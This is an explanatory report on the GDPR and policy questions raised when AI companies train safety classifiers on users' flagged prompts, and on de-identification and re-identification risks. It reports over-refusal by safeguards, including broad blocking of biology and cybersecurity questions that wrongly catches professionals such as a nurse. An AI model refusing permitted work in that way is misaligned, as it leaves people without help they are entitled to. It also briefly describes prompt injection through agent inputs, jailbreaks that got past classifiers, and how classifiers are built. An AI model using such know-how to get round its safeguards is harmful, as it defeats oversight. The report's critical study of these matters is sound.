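# Legal and ethical limits on training AI safety systems with users' flagged prompts

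## What is a flagged prompt, and how does it become training data?

Companies that run AI assistants use automated systems to check users' messages for signs of misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon or an attempt to get around the assistant's safety rules. The systems flag messages that look suspicious. Companies often keep flagged messages longer than ordinary ones, and some train their safety systems on them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the right to do this under a safety exception, which applies even when a user has opted out of training, according to the copy of its privacy policy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

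Whether the practice is lawful and fair is an open question. Attackers keep changing their methods, and a safeguard that is never trained on real attacks may miss new ones. But many of the people who wrote the flagged messages were doing nothing wrong, and some messages contain details about people who have never used the assistant. European data protection law has general rules for such material. Few courts or regulators, if any, have applied them to flagged prompts, so much of the legal analysis has to rely on analogies to similar cases.

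A flagged prompt is an input to a deployed AI system that an automated check, a user report or a human reviewer has marked as a possible attack or policy violation. The flag does not establish that the user did anything wrong, and often nobody looks into it further.

### Where flags come from

Many flags start with a safety classifier, a separate model or small add-on that scores prompts or outputs for harm and can block, reroute or report them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers alongside reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a short fingerprint of the content with those of known harmful material.

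Other flags depend on an account's behavior over time. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scores customers on how often their traffic contains harmful content, how severe that content is and whether repeated attempts suggest intent. A prompt that would pass on its own can therefore be reviewed because of what the same customer sent earlier. OpenAI also looks across conversations, reasoning that some risks only become clear in a longer pattern.

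People also flag prompts. OpenAI accepts reports about shared ChatGPT conversations, and its *Transparency & content moderation* also lists notices from outside parties as a source. The company employs investigators too. In a transparency report on 2024, it described targeted human searches for particular harms, such as fraud.

Users don't always write the text that gets flagged. AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with tools, read web pages, e-mails and files, any of which can contain hidden instructions aimed at the agent. One of the six datasets in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) covers this situation, with requests placed inside a tool output, an e-mail or a web page. If a classifier flags such an exchange in real use, the record contains the words of whoever wrote the page, along with the task, and perhaps the private files, of the user the attacker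 targeted.

Users also paste in information about other people. *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a user losing their account after screening job candidates' resumes for computer security roles. The story is unverified, but if it is accurate, a conversation flagged for hacking contained the work histories of people who did not know about it.

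### The path of one prompt

In an invented case, a nurse at a hospital in Ghent, Belgium, wants to test whether a consumer AI assistant will discuss dangerous doses of medication. The nurse has switched off training in the account settings. The nurse asks how much of a heart drug would kill a patient and, to make the question realistic, gives the full name of a patient on the ward and mentions that the patient has kidney failure.

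The next steps differ between companies. Their public documents cover scoring, storage and review in some detail, but contain much less about labeling and maintaining training sets. Ordinary machine-learning practice is the best available guide to those two steps.

Scoring can begin before the assistant answers and continue while it writes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage system that guards Anthropic's models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each piece of text). In simplified form, the probe calculates

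p = σ(W·ψ + b)

where p is the estimated probability of harm, ψ stands for the activations, W and b are numbers fixed by training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score passes a threshold, a second and larger classifier reads the prompt and the answer together. The system then takes a weighted average of the two raw scores, before the squeezing step, and stops the answer if the result is too high. Other products respond differently. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a request in a guarded field, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model and tells the user.

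The nurse's question mentions a drug and a lethal dose, so it could plausibly get a high score. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. The classifier still catches toxicology requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning useful for both treatment and harm.

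The company then saves the prompt and the output, typically with the account, the time and the score. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) set a 30-day retention period in June for business customers of its most capable models who previously had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them. Anthropic's reason was that its systems can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. It deletes the data automatically after 30 days, with exceptions that include flagged content.

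The prompt may then go to review. At Microsoft, a language model usually does the first check, and an employee reviews the prompt if the automated result is too uncertain. For customers' deployments in the European Economic Area, Microsoft uses reviewers in that area and stores the prompts in the customer's chosen geography. Anthropic limits human review to a small group of approved staff and records each access in a log that they cannot alter. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and past behavior, because automated systems can miss intent. This context would help the nurse, since it might show a professional running a test. But during human review, a stranger also reads the patient's name and diagnosis, before any training has taken place.

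The reviewer, or another model, then labels the exchange, in the simplest scheme with a 1 for harmful or a 0 for harmless. A flagged prompt that turns out to be harmless is also useful for training, because it shows where the classifier made a mistake. Anthropic says it retains traffic on its most capable models partly to reduce false positives, which are harmless requests that trigger a safeguard. The nurse's prompt could therefore enter a training set whether the reviewer finds it harmful or harmless.

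Before that, the company may de-identify the text. It can cut the link to the account and run software that replaces names. If someone can still restore the link with separately held information, the data is pseudonymized. It is anonymized only if nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. The software would probably catch the patient's name in the nurse's prompt, but the kidney failure, the drug and any mention of the ward could stay because the question is about them. Editing can also damage the data. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that its own de-identification process made some answers look like fabrications in a test for deceptive behavior.

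The labeled copy then goes into a dataset that is usually separate from the user's chat history, so deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the copy.

During training, the classifier scores the example, compares its score with the label and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. It does this for thousands or millions of examples. Training a probe on the nurse's words shifts W and b slightly. Probes are small. One that Wu and Wei trained for a model with seven billion parameters had 100,352 weights. A classifier built from a language model is far larger and has more capacity to retain details of its training examples.

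Last, engineers choose a threshold, test the new classifier and deploy it, and it starts producing new flags. An adaptive safety system is a set of safeguards that engineers keep updating through this loop, using newly observed attacks. The loop is unlikely to end, because a probe needs retraining with new labels for each new model and each new area of harm.

A flagged prompt does not necessarily become training data. Microsoft does not use customers' prompts to improve its content filter without consent. Anthropic lists inputs and outputs flagged for violating its usage policy among its training data. It acknowledges that the material it gathers will incidentally contain some personal information.

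### Four things a company can build from it

The simplest thing to make from a flagged prompt is a blocking rule. The company adds a phrase, pattern or fingerprint to a list, and the system refuses whatever matches. This involves no training, and an engineer can remove an entry in a moment, but a small change in wording may defeat the rule. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible method. The system keeps a library of attacks paired with safe responses, finds the entries most similar to each new prompt and shows them to the model as examples. It needs no retraining, but the library has to hold the attack text in readable form.

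A trained safety classifier generalizes better because it can recognize attacks that are similar to its training examples but not identical. It outputs a score, so it cannot reproduce the nurse's prompt for another user.

The company can also train the main model to refuse by showing it the flagged prompt together with the answer it should have given. This is the most worrying of the four uses for the patient in Ghent, because the main model writes text for the public, and such models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

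Finally, a test set measures a model without changing it, provided that the company keeps the test out of training. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from difficult examples in real traffic that its existing models handled poorly. It also takes de-identified conversations, has a new model rewrite the last answer, and checks how often the new answers break the rules. Someone has to keep the conversations for as long as the test is in use.

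These differences matter legally. A company can delete the nurse's prompt from a list or a test set, but removing it from a trained model is a separate technical problem.

### Why developers want real attacks

Attack styles change after a product's release. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers stopped most known attacks, but further testing revealed two broad families that got past them, so Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system. In its report on 2024, OpenAI similarly said it watched real use because it could not predict every way people would abuse its technology.

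Chen and colleagues measured the problem on three openly available models. On average, an attack that was new to the defense succeeded 53.4% of the time against the unprotected models. A fixed set of safety examples lowered that rate only to 40.6%, and adding examples of a different attack did no better, at 42.5%. A few examples of the same attack lowered it much further.

This is good evidence that a defense needs examples of new attacks, but weaker evidence that the examples must come from users. The "new" attacks in that experiment came from a research benchmark, and people paid to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers found many of them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained the original system on synthetic data, which a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They got additional harmless examples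 from outside contractors and avoided production data. Anthropic also began with the rules when it updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. It rewrote them, consulted experts, generated new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

Cunningham and colleagues, whose system also relied on synthetic training data, suggest that data more representative of production traffic could yield better classifiers, but they do not estimate how much better.

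### How many flagged conversations are attacks?

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks. A classifier catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rare event.

The classifier catches 950 attacks and misses 50. Of the 999,000 other conversations it flags 9,990. The share of flagged conversations that are attacks is

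950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

More than nine in ten flagged conversations are harmless, even though the classifier sounds accurate, because harmless conversations outnumber attacks by 999 to 1. At that ratio, a 1% false-flag rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. The result depends heavily on this rate. If it were 0.1%, the classifier would make 999 false flags, and just under half of the flagged conversations would be attacks.

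Companies rarely publish the figures that this calculation needs. They do publish rates of refusal or intervention, and these count different things.

| Source | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | Increase in refusals on Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points |
| Cunningham and colleagues, December 2025 | Traffic passed to the second classifier | about 5.5% |
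| Cunningham and colleagues, December 2025 | Queries refused | 0.05% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 conversation turns with output that may break the harassment policy, estimated without other safeguards | about 0.056% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5 sessions in which a safeguard triggers | under 5% |

None of these figures is a false-flag rate, though the 0.05% comes closest. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused, while Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes it as refusals of harmless queries. The figure comes from a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Under either definition, the false-flag rate was far below the invented 1%.

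The same trial shows that how much data a company stores can depend heavily on what it counts as "flagged". Out of every million queries, about 55,000 (5.5%) went to the second classifier, and the system refused about 500 (0.05%). A company that stored every query its first classifier marked as suspicious would keep roughly 110 times as many as one that stored only refusals, even though its second classifier would have let about 99% of those queries pass.

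Fable 5's rate is higher because Anthropic chose to intervene broadly. In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut biology-related interventions by about 85%, so most of the earlier ones were on requests the company later chose to allow. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. However, Anthropic said in its documentation for the later Fable 5.1 that its cybersecurity classifiers would still block some benign uses out of caution.

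An average also doesn't show who gets flagged. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site deeplearning.ai, reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in its benchmarks. Benchmark questions are not ordinary traffic, but that rate is far higher than "under 5% of sessions". False flags are concentrated among people whose work touches dangerous subjects, such as a nurse who asks about lethal doses.

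### The law in outline

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It has applied since May 2018 and also covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It binds organizations established in that area, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behavior there. An American AI company with users in Belgium is therefore subject to it.

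Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The nurse's prompt contains personal data about the patient, whose name and illness it includes, and about the nurse, whose account it is linked to. Article 9 gives health information extra protection. "Processing" covers almost anything an organization can do with data, including storing, reading, labeling and deleting them.

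The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. For consumer chats, the AI company is normally the controller, and Anthropic describes itself that way in the July 2026 privacy policy that ConductAtlas reproduces. If the hospital had bought the assistant as a business service, the hospital would usually be the controller and the AI company its processor. But under Article 28(10), a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data counts as a controller for that use. An AI company that trained its own classifier on the hospital's flagged prompts, for its own ends, would therefore probably count as a controller for that training, though this is an inference from the article's text and no ruling on flagged prompts confirms it.

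Article 5 sets out the principles that every controller must follow:

- **Lawfulness, fairness and transparency:** the controller needs a legal ground, must treat people fairly and must tell them what it does with their data.
- **Purpose limitation:** the controller may not use data collected for a stated purpose for an incompatible one.
- **Data minimization:** the controller may use only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose.
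- **Accuracy:** the controller must take reasonable steps to correct or erase data that are wrong.
- **Storage limitation:** the controller may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires.
- **Integrity and confidentiality:** the controller must protect data against unauthorized access, loss and damage.
- **Accountability:** the controller must be able to demonstrate that it follows the other six.

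## What do AI companies say they do with flagged conversations?

AI companies describe how they use people's data mainly in privacy policies and help pages, which tend to give flagged conversations a sentence or two. Anthropic says explicitly that it trains on them even after a user has opted out. OpenAI's European policy contains no such exception to the opt-out, although it leaves some room to use de-identified content. The practices of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are much less clear. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of all six companies, but the practices it tabulated did not include training on flagged chats.

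### Anthropic's safety exception

The exception is part of the consumer privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, which covers Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. Users of these plans can switch off training in their settings. But according to the copy of the policy on ConductAtlas, Anthropic "will use" inputs and outputs for "model improvement" even after an opt-out if the user has reported the material, for example with the feedback buttons, or if Anthropic has flagged the conversation for safety review. Anthropic says it uses flagged conversations to "detect harmful content, enforce our policies, or advance AI safety research".

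The first two purposes are about catching misuse, but the third could cover much more, because AI safety research also includes work on how models reason and whether they deceive people.

The exception also does not limit which models Anthropic may train. In a separate passage on de-identification, the company says it separates flagged content from the user ID and uses it to train its "trust and safety internal classification and generative models". Generative models write text, as Claude does. The word "internal" suggests that the public Claude models are not included, but the exception itself does not contain that word. The exception seems to permit training Claude to refuse a new kind of attack, since this would arguably help Anthropic enforce its policies.

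Anthropic's help page describes a narrower use of flagged chats than the policy allows. The March 16 version of *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) says the purpose is to detect violations and enforce the company's usage policy, including by "training models for use by our Safeguards team", which monitors Claude for misuse. The page does not mention safety research. A user who read only this page could reasonably conclude that flagged chats are used only to train misuse detectors.

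According to the help page, the data Anthropic may use to improve its models include the whole related conversation, attached content, and the user's style preferences. If the nurse in Ghent gave the patient's name in the first message and asked about the lethal dose in the fifth, a flag on the fifth could add both messages to that data. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat.

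Anthropic's policy on incognito chats is less clear. The company promises not to use them to improve Claude, but it does not mention flagged chats in that promise, and training a separate classifier arguably does not count as improving Claude.

The exception for reported material could also surprise users. If the assistant wrongly refuses the nurse's question and the nurse presses the thumbs-down button to complain, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, regardless of the nurse's settings or whether a classifier flagged anything. People who are wrongly flagged have more reason than most to press that button.

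### How the wording changed

Even before it introduced the opt-out, Anthropic reserved the right to train on flagged chats without asking users. In an early, undated version of its *Privacy Policy*, the company promised not to train on users' chats unless they opted in, reported the material or had a conversation flagged.

The purposes used to be narrower. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), effective February 19, allowed the company to use flagged conversations to "improve our ability to detect and enforce our Usage Policy", including by "training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". The early version has the same wording, and the 2026 help page still follows it closely, with only the team's name changed.

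In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would move its consumer plans from opt-in to opt-out training. Existing users had until October 8 to accept the new terms and decide whether to opt out, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025). Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes in online services' terms, pointed out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that opting out did not cover flagged material.

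The policy effective January 12, 2026 already included the words "advance AI safety research", which Anthropic probably added with the 2025 switch. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a dated list of changes, describes the January edits as minor: a link to a health data policy and a rearrangement of regional notices. The 2025 switch is the only change listed between February 2025 and January 2026 that concerned training on users' chats.

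In its summary of that switch, Anthropic explained the new training choice and the longer retention period, but did not mention a wider purpose for flagged chats. Similarly, in its summary of the July 2026 policy, Anthropic assures users that they can control whether their conversations improve its models, but does not mention the exception. Anthropic did not hide the exception, which is in the full policy, but someone who relied on the summaries would not have learned of it.

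The July 2026 version kept the three purposes but changed the description of what counts as flagged. In January, the passage on de-identification covered content flagged "for potentially violating our Usage Policy". Since July it has covered content flagged "for harmful content or for potentially violating our policies". Read literally, the new wording can cover a chat even if nobody suspects the user of breaking a rule, such as when someone pastes in a threatening message they received and asks how to respond.

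The wording may have changed again since then. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists a further revision on September 12 that added eleven sentences and modified two.

### How long Anthropic keeps flagged chats

When a consumer deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat for up to two years, and the trust and safety classification scores for up to seven years.

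An automated flag is enough to start these longer periods. The page includes no requirement that a person confirm the violation first, and no shorter period for chats that a reviewer later clears. If most flagged chats are harmless, as in the previous section's example, most of the chats that Anthropic keeps for two years will be harmless too.

The scores contain far less information than the chats, but Anthropic can keep them five years longer. After it deletes a chat, it may still have a record that a classifier flagged the account's conversation as suspicious. If the user disputed the score, it would be hard for anyone to check it without the text.

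Anthropic may also keep chats for more than two years. It reserves the right to keep them for as long as it needs to combat violations, and to keep de-identified data longer for research or statistics. Since it removes the user ID from flagged content before training on it, it might consider a training copy de-identified and keep it longer than the original, but the page does not make this clear. For users who allow training, Anthropic does give a limit of five years for keeping data in de-identified form.

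### OpenAI's European policy

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on June 4, separates monitoring for misuse from training. The company reserves the right to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Opting out of training does not turn off this monitoring.

OpenAI uses a user's content to improve its models if training is enabled or the user provides feedback. It says this training improves safety as well as general capabilities, which suggests that the setting also governs safety training. The policy has no separate exception for flagged chats. The nurse's opt-out would therefore probably keep the conversation out of training at OpenAI, unless the nurse pressed a feedback button.

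OpenAI also de-identifies personal data and uses the result to improve its services and conduct research, without tying this to the training setting. This may leave a gap, because the company could argue that the provision covers a de-identified copy of a flagged chat. That argument would depend partly on whether the copy still counts as personal data, which is often hard to establish for free text.

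OpenAI is much vaguer than Anthropic about retention. It normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but may keep content longer for safety or legal reasons. If it bans content or an account for breaking its rules, it may keep that data "to protect our services" from further abuse. The policy lists factors that OpenAI considers when deciding how long to keep data, such as its sensitivity and the risk of harm if it leaked, but a user cannot work out a deletion date from them.

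OpenAI and Anthropic both name legitimate interests as a legal ground for training on users' content. OpenAI cites its own interests and those of third parties and "broader society". Anthropic also lists consent and scientific research as grounds. Anthropic's list of purposes has no separate entry for training on flagged chats, which could fall under either model training or abuse prevention. For abuse prevention, the company also cites legal obligations and vital interests. Legitimate interests is the ground the two entries share, and it best fits users who have refused training, because their refusal makes it hard to claim consent.

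Both companies share some flagged material with outside parties. Since July, Anthropic's policy has listed investigating abuse and safety problems as one reason to share data with service providers. OpenAI uses outside vendors for safety services and may share information about a user's activity with "industry peers" to detect fraud or protect the public.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Europe) |
|---|---|---|
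| Date of consumer policy | July 8, 2026 | June 4, 2026 |
| Trains on flagged chats after an opt-out | Yes | No exception stated |
| Models it may train on them | Safety classifiers and internal generative models; others not ruled out | None stated |
| Retention of flagged chats | Up to 2 years, longer if needed to combat violations | No fixed period |
| Retention of classification scores | Up to 7 years | None stated |
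| Who may see flagged chats | Safeguards team, service providers | Reviewers, safety vendors |
| Legal grounds listed for training | Legitimate interests, consent, scientific research | Legitimate interests |

### Business customers

Neither consumer policy applies to content the companies handle for business customers. Separate agreements govern that content, so Anthropic's safety exception does not automatically extend to it. King and colleagues found that companies typically left business customers' data out of training. OpenAI required organizations to opt in before it would train on their data.

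Being a business customer makes less difference to retention. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a default of 30 days for prompts that developers send through its programming interface, but the same two- and seven-year periods apply once a classifier flags a chat. Monitoring is also the same for businesses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026, version effective November 12) applies to consumers, businesses and people who use other companies' products built on Claude.

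If the nurse had used the hospital's business account, the consumer exception would not have applied, but Anthropic could still have kept the conversation for two years.

Anthropic later offered the businesses that had lost zero data retention in June a way to hold the data themselves. It announced this option in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The option was available by November 23, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

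### What a comparison of six companies found

King and colleagues at Stanford University studied the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They chose these six companies because all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. By some estimates, the six had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

For each company, the researchers started with the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to relevant documents. They also opened new accounts and collected the policies that appeared during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. This gave them 28 documents.

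They then coded the texts by hand, marking each passage about a practice such as collection, retention or sharing. Most categories came from California's consumer privacy law, with some from the GDPR and some new ones for AI training. A second team member checked each person's coding. The researchers did not use language models for this work because they worried about errors.

They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. That includes Anthropic, which announced its switch to opt-out training before the study came out. Their main findings on training and retention were as follows.

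| Company | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are uncertain. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a short notice in its chatbot. For Google, the table lists a way to opt out, but the text of the study says the company offers no clear way to do so.

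The retention column has a "yes" for only three companies, but King and colleagues write elsewhere that all six appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Both can be true if the table describes ordinary chats and the text describes exceptions. In that case, the exceptions matter more for flagged chats, which are the most likely to end up in a safety investigation.

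According to the study, Google kept chats for 18 months by default, but for three years if a reviewer had read them, even though it disconnected those chats from the user's account. It warned users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. That warning does little to protect the patient in Ghent, who had no say in what the nurse typed. At Meta, contract workers told reporters that they routinely saw identifiable information in chats, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

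Only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal data, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, before training. The other companies might do the same without mentioning it in the documents the researchers collected.

For flagged prompts, the study is most useful as background on how the companies treated chats in general. It also shows how scattered the information was, since the researchers needed six documents to piece together OpenAI's practices alone. The study focused on US law, and companies can have different terms for Europe, as OpenAI does. It does not establish whether Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon trained on flagged chats after an opt-out. Its findings about these four companies are more than a year old, and all of them may have changed their terms since.

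### What policies cannot show

A privacy policy sets out what a company allows itself to do, but not how often the company does it. King and colleagues argue that when a policy says "may", readers should assume that the company is training on the chats unless it rules this out. That assumption is sensible for a cautious user, but "may" is weak evidence about practice, since companies also reserve rights that they rarely use. Anthropic's "will use" is stronger evidence, but it does not show whether the company trains on every flagged chat or on a small selection.

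None of these policies gives the number of chats that the company flags. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a related analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, which found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That would be about five conversations if the percentage refers to the whole sample. The figure covers a single topic and counts violations that the analysis found, not conversations that the company flagged.

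The companies also don't say how many flagged chats enter training, or what share of them a person reads first. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the safety exception affects a few hundred users a year or a few million.

The public also cannot verify that a company follows its own policy, for example by deleting flagged chats after two years. A data protection authority can, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand information from a company and access the personal data it holds. Anthropic's data controller for users in the European Economic Area is an Irish company, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission would normally lead an investigation of Anthropic.

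## Does removing the user's identity take a flagged prompt outside the law?

Removing the user's identity usually does not take a flagged prompt outside the law. A prompt falls outside the GDPR only if it is anonymous, and removing the user's account number rarely makes it so. The company can often link the prompt back to the account, and the text may identify the user or somebody else.

Under the July 2026 policy on ConductAtlas, Anthropic separates flagged content from the user ID before training but "may re-identify the Inputs or Outputs" to enforce its usage policy or terms of service against the user responsible. The January version allowed re-identification only to enforce the usage policy.

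### When is a person identifiable?

The definition of personal data in Article 4(1) of the GDPR depends on whether a person is "identifiable". Recital 26, one of the regulation's introductory notes, explains that a company judging this has to consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, time and available technology.

A person can be identified without being named. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A street camera shows many people in black suits and many people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. That combination picks out one individual, who can then be treated differently from everyone else. Data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of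 picking someone out in this way is insignificant, though it need not be zero.

The final guidelines may differ from the draft, which was open for consultation until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed changing the legal definition of personal data.

Suppose Anthropic replaces the nurse's account number with a random code and stores the table that matches codes to accounts on another server. The training team sees only the code, which lowers the risk of misuse. But the company still has the table, so the prompt is pseudonymized rather than anonymized, and it remains personal data for Anthropic. The same applies to any method that lets the company find the account again when it wants to ban someone.

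Anthropic could instead make a training copy with no code and keep the account number only with the original. The training copy would not be anonymous while the original exists, which could be two years or more, because a text search would match the two. After Anthropic deletes the original, the training copy could become anonymous if nothing in the text identifies anyone. These conclusions come from applying the general test, not from a ruling on flagged prompts.

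The EDPB also warns companies not to describe data as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. Anthropic's policy covers flagged content under the heading "Aggregated or De-Identified Information". The EDPB adopted its draft a month after Anthropic published that policy, and the draft is not binding. Even so, a regulator could reasonably find the heading misleading for content that Anthropic may re-identify.

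Even if anonymization succeeded, the law would still apply to collecting, flagging and reviewing the prompt, and to the anonymization itself, because the company handles personal data at each step. According to the EDPB, anonymization needs either its own legal ground or the same ground as the processing it is part of. For the patient's health information, the company also needs an exception under Article 9.

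### What if an outside vendor receives the prompts?

An AI company might send flagged prompts to a vendor for labeling but keep the table that links them to accounts. The closest ruling to this situation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it intervened at the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it invited shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. They had to prove their identity before submitting comments through an online form. The SRB gave each comment a random 33-digit code, and the staff who read the comments could not see who had written them.

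In June 2019, the SRB sent 1,104 comments to the audit firm Deloitte, with the codes but without the database that linked them to names. Several people complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment in September 2025.

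The Court of Justice held that pseudonymized data are not always personal data for everyone. The data in this case remained personal data for the SRB, which had the database. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither reverse the pseudonymization nor identify a comment's author by other means, such as cross-checking the comment with other information. The court did not decide whether Deloitte met those conditions.

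The court decided that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte, because that duty arises when the controller collects the data and does not depend on what the recipient can find out later. The court also held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets the concepts that regulation shares with the GDPR in the same way.

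Whether flagged prompts are personal data for a vendor depends largely on who decides what the vendor does with them. A vendor that labels prompts on the AI company's instructions is a processor. The EDPB would then treat the prompts as personal data for the vendor too, because the AI company can identify the users. The EDPB argues that companies could otherwise avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the work. It takes this view in a draft, and *EDPS v SRB* does not settle the point.

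If a vendor uses the prompts for its own purposes, such as developing its own attack detector, whether it holds personal data depends on its own ability to identify people. A contract forbidding it from trying to identify them would help only a little, because the EDPB accepts contractual bans as a supplement to technical measures but does not treat them like bans in law.

The nurse's message contains the patient's full name, so anyone who can read it, including the vendor, holds personal data about the patient, even if they don't have the account table and never find out who the nurse is.

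### What the text still reveals

Even if software also removes the patient's name, a colleague of the nurse might recognize the patient from the ward, the kidney failure and the heart drug. Under the EDPB's approach, this matters only if such a colleague could plausibly access the data, so strict access controls make a difference.

The conversation also contains clues to the nurse's identity, such as profession, workplace, writing style and language. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), a benchmark study of re-identification from prompts, describes non-English conversations as so rare in its data that the language alone makes them trivial to re-identify. On a service with millions of users, writing in Dutch would narrow the search considerably but would not identify the nurse by itself.

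Several conversations from the same user reveal more about them than a single conversation does. The same benchmark includes 3,989 conversations between programmers and AI coding agents from 146 users, an average of about 27 each. If a dataset labels all of a user's sessions with the same ID, a reader can combine a job mentioned on Monday with a town mentioned on Friday. Safety teams may want to keep this link so they can spot attacks spread over many requests.

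Removing the shared code makes this harder but does not always prevent it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split individual Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later profile and tested whether language models could match the two. Their system extracted details that hint at identity, searched for similar profiles and then compared the best candidates. They concluded that pseudonymous users can no longer rely on being hard to find.

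A large training set is even harder to anonymize. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. If some records remain identifiable and the company does not handle them separately, the GDPR covers the entire dataset.

Imagine 100,000 flagged conversations that each contain one identifying name, and software that misses only one name in 10,000. On average, 10 names remain. If the misses are independent of each other, the probability that the software catches every name is

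0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. These numbers are invented, and a missed name does not always identify someone. But software that is excellent on individual prompts can still fail to anonymize a large collection.

### How well does re-identification work on chats?

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT logs from a research group with at most 12 potential users. A language model selected 30 privacy-relevant conversations from 1,916 sessions, and the researchers replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders. In the case they describe, an AI agent used hints about location and employer to find a broad set of candidates, then narrowed it to a few people using clues about the person's role, research topic and publications. The agent then compared events mentioned in the chats with public career histories and correctly named a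 member of the group.

That single success does not show how often redaction fails. The researchers did not know which member had written which session, so they could confirm that the person belonged to the group, but not that the agent had matched the conversation to the right member. There is also usually more public information about a researcher than about a hospital nurse.

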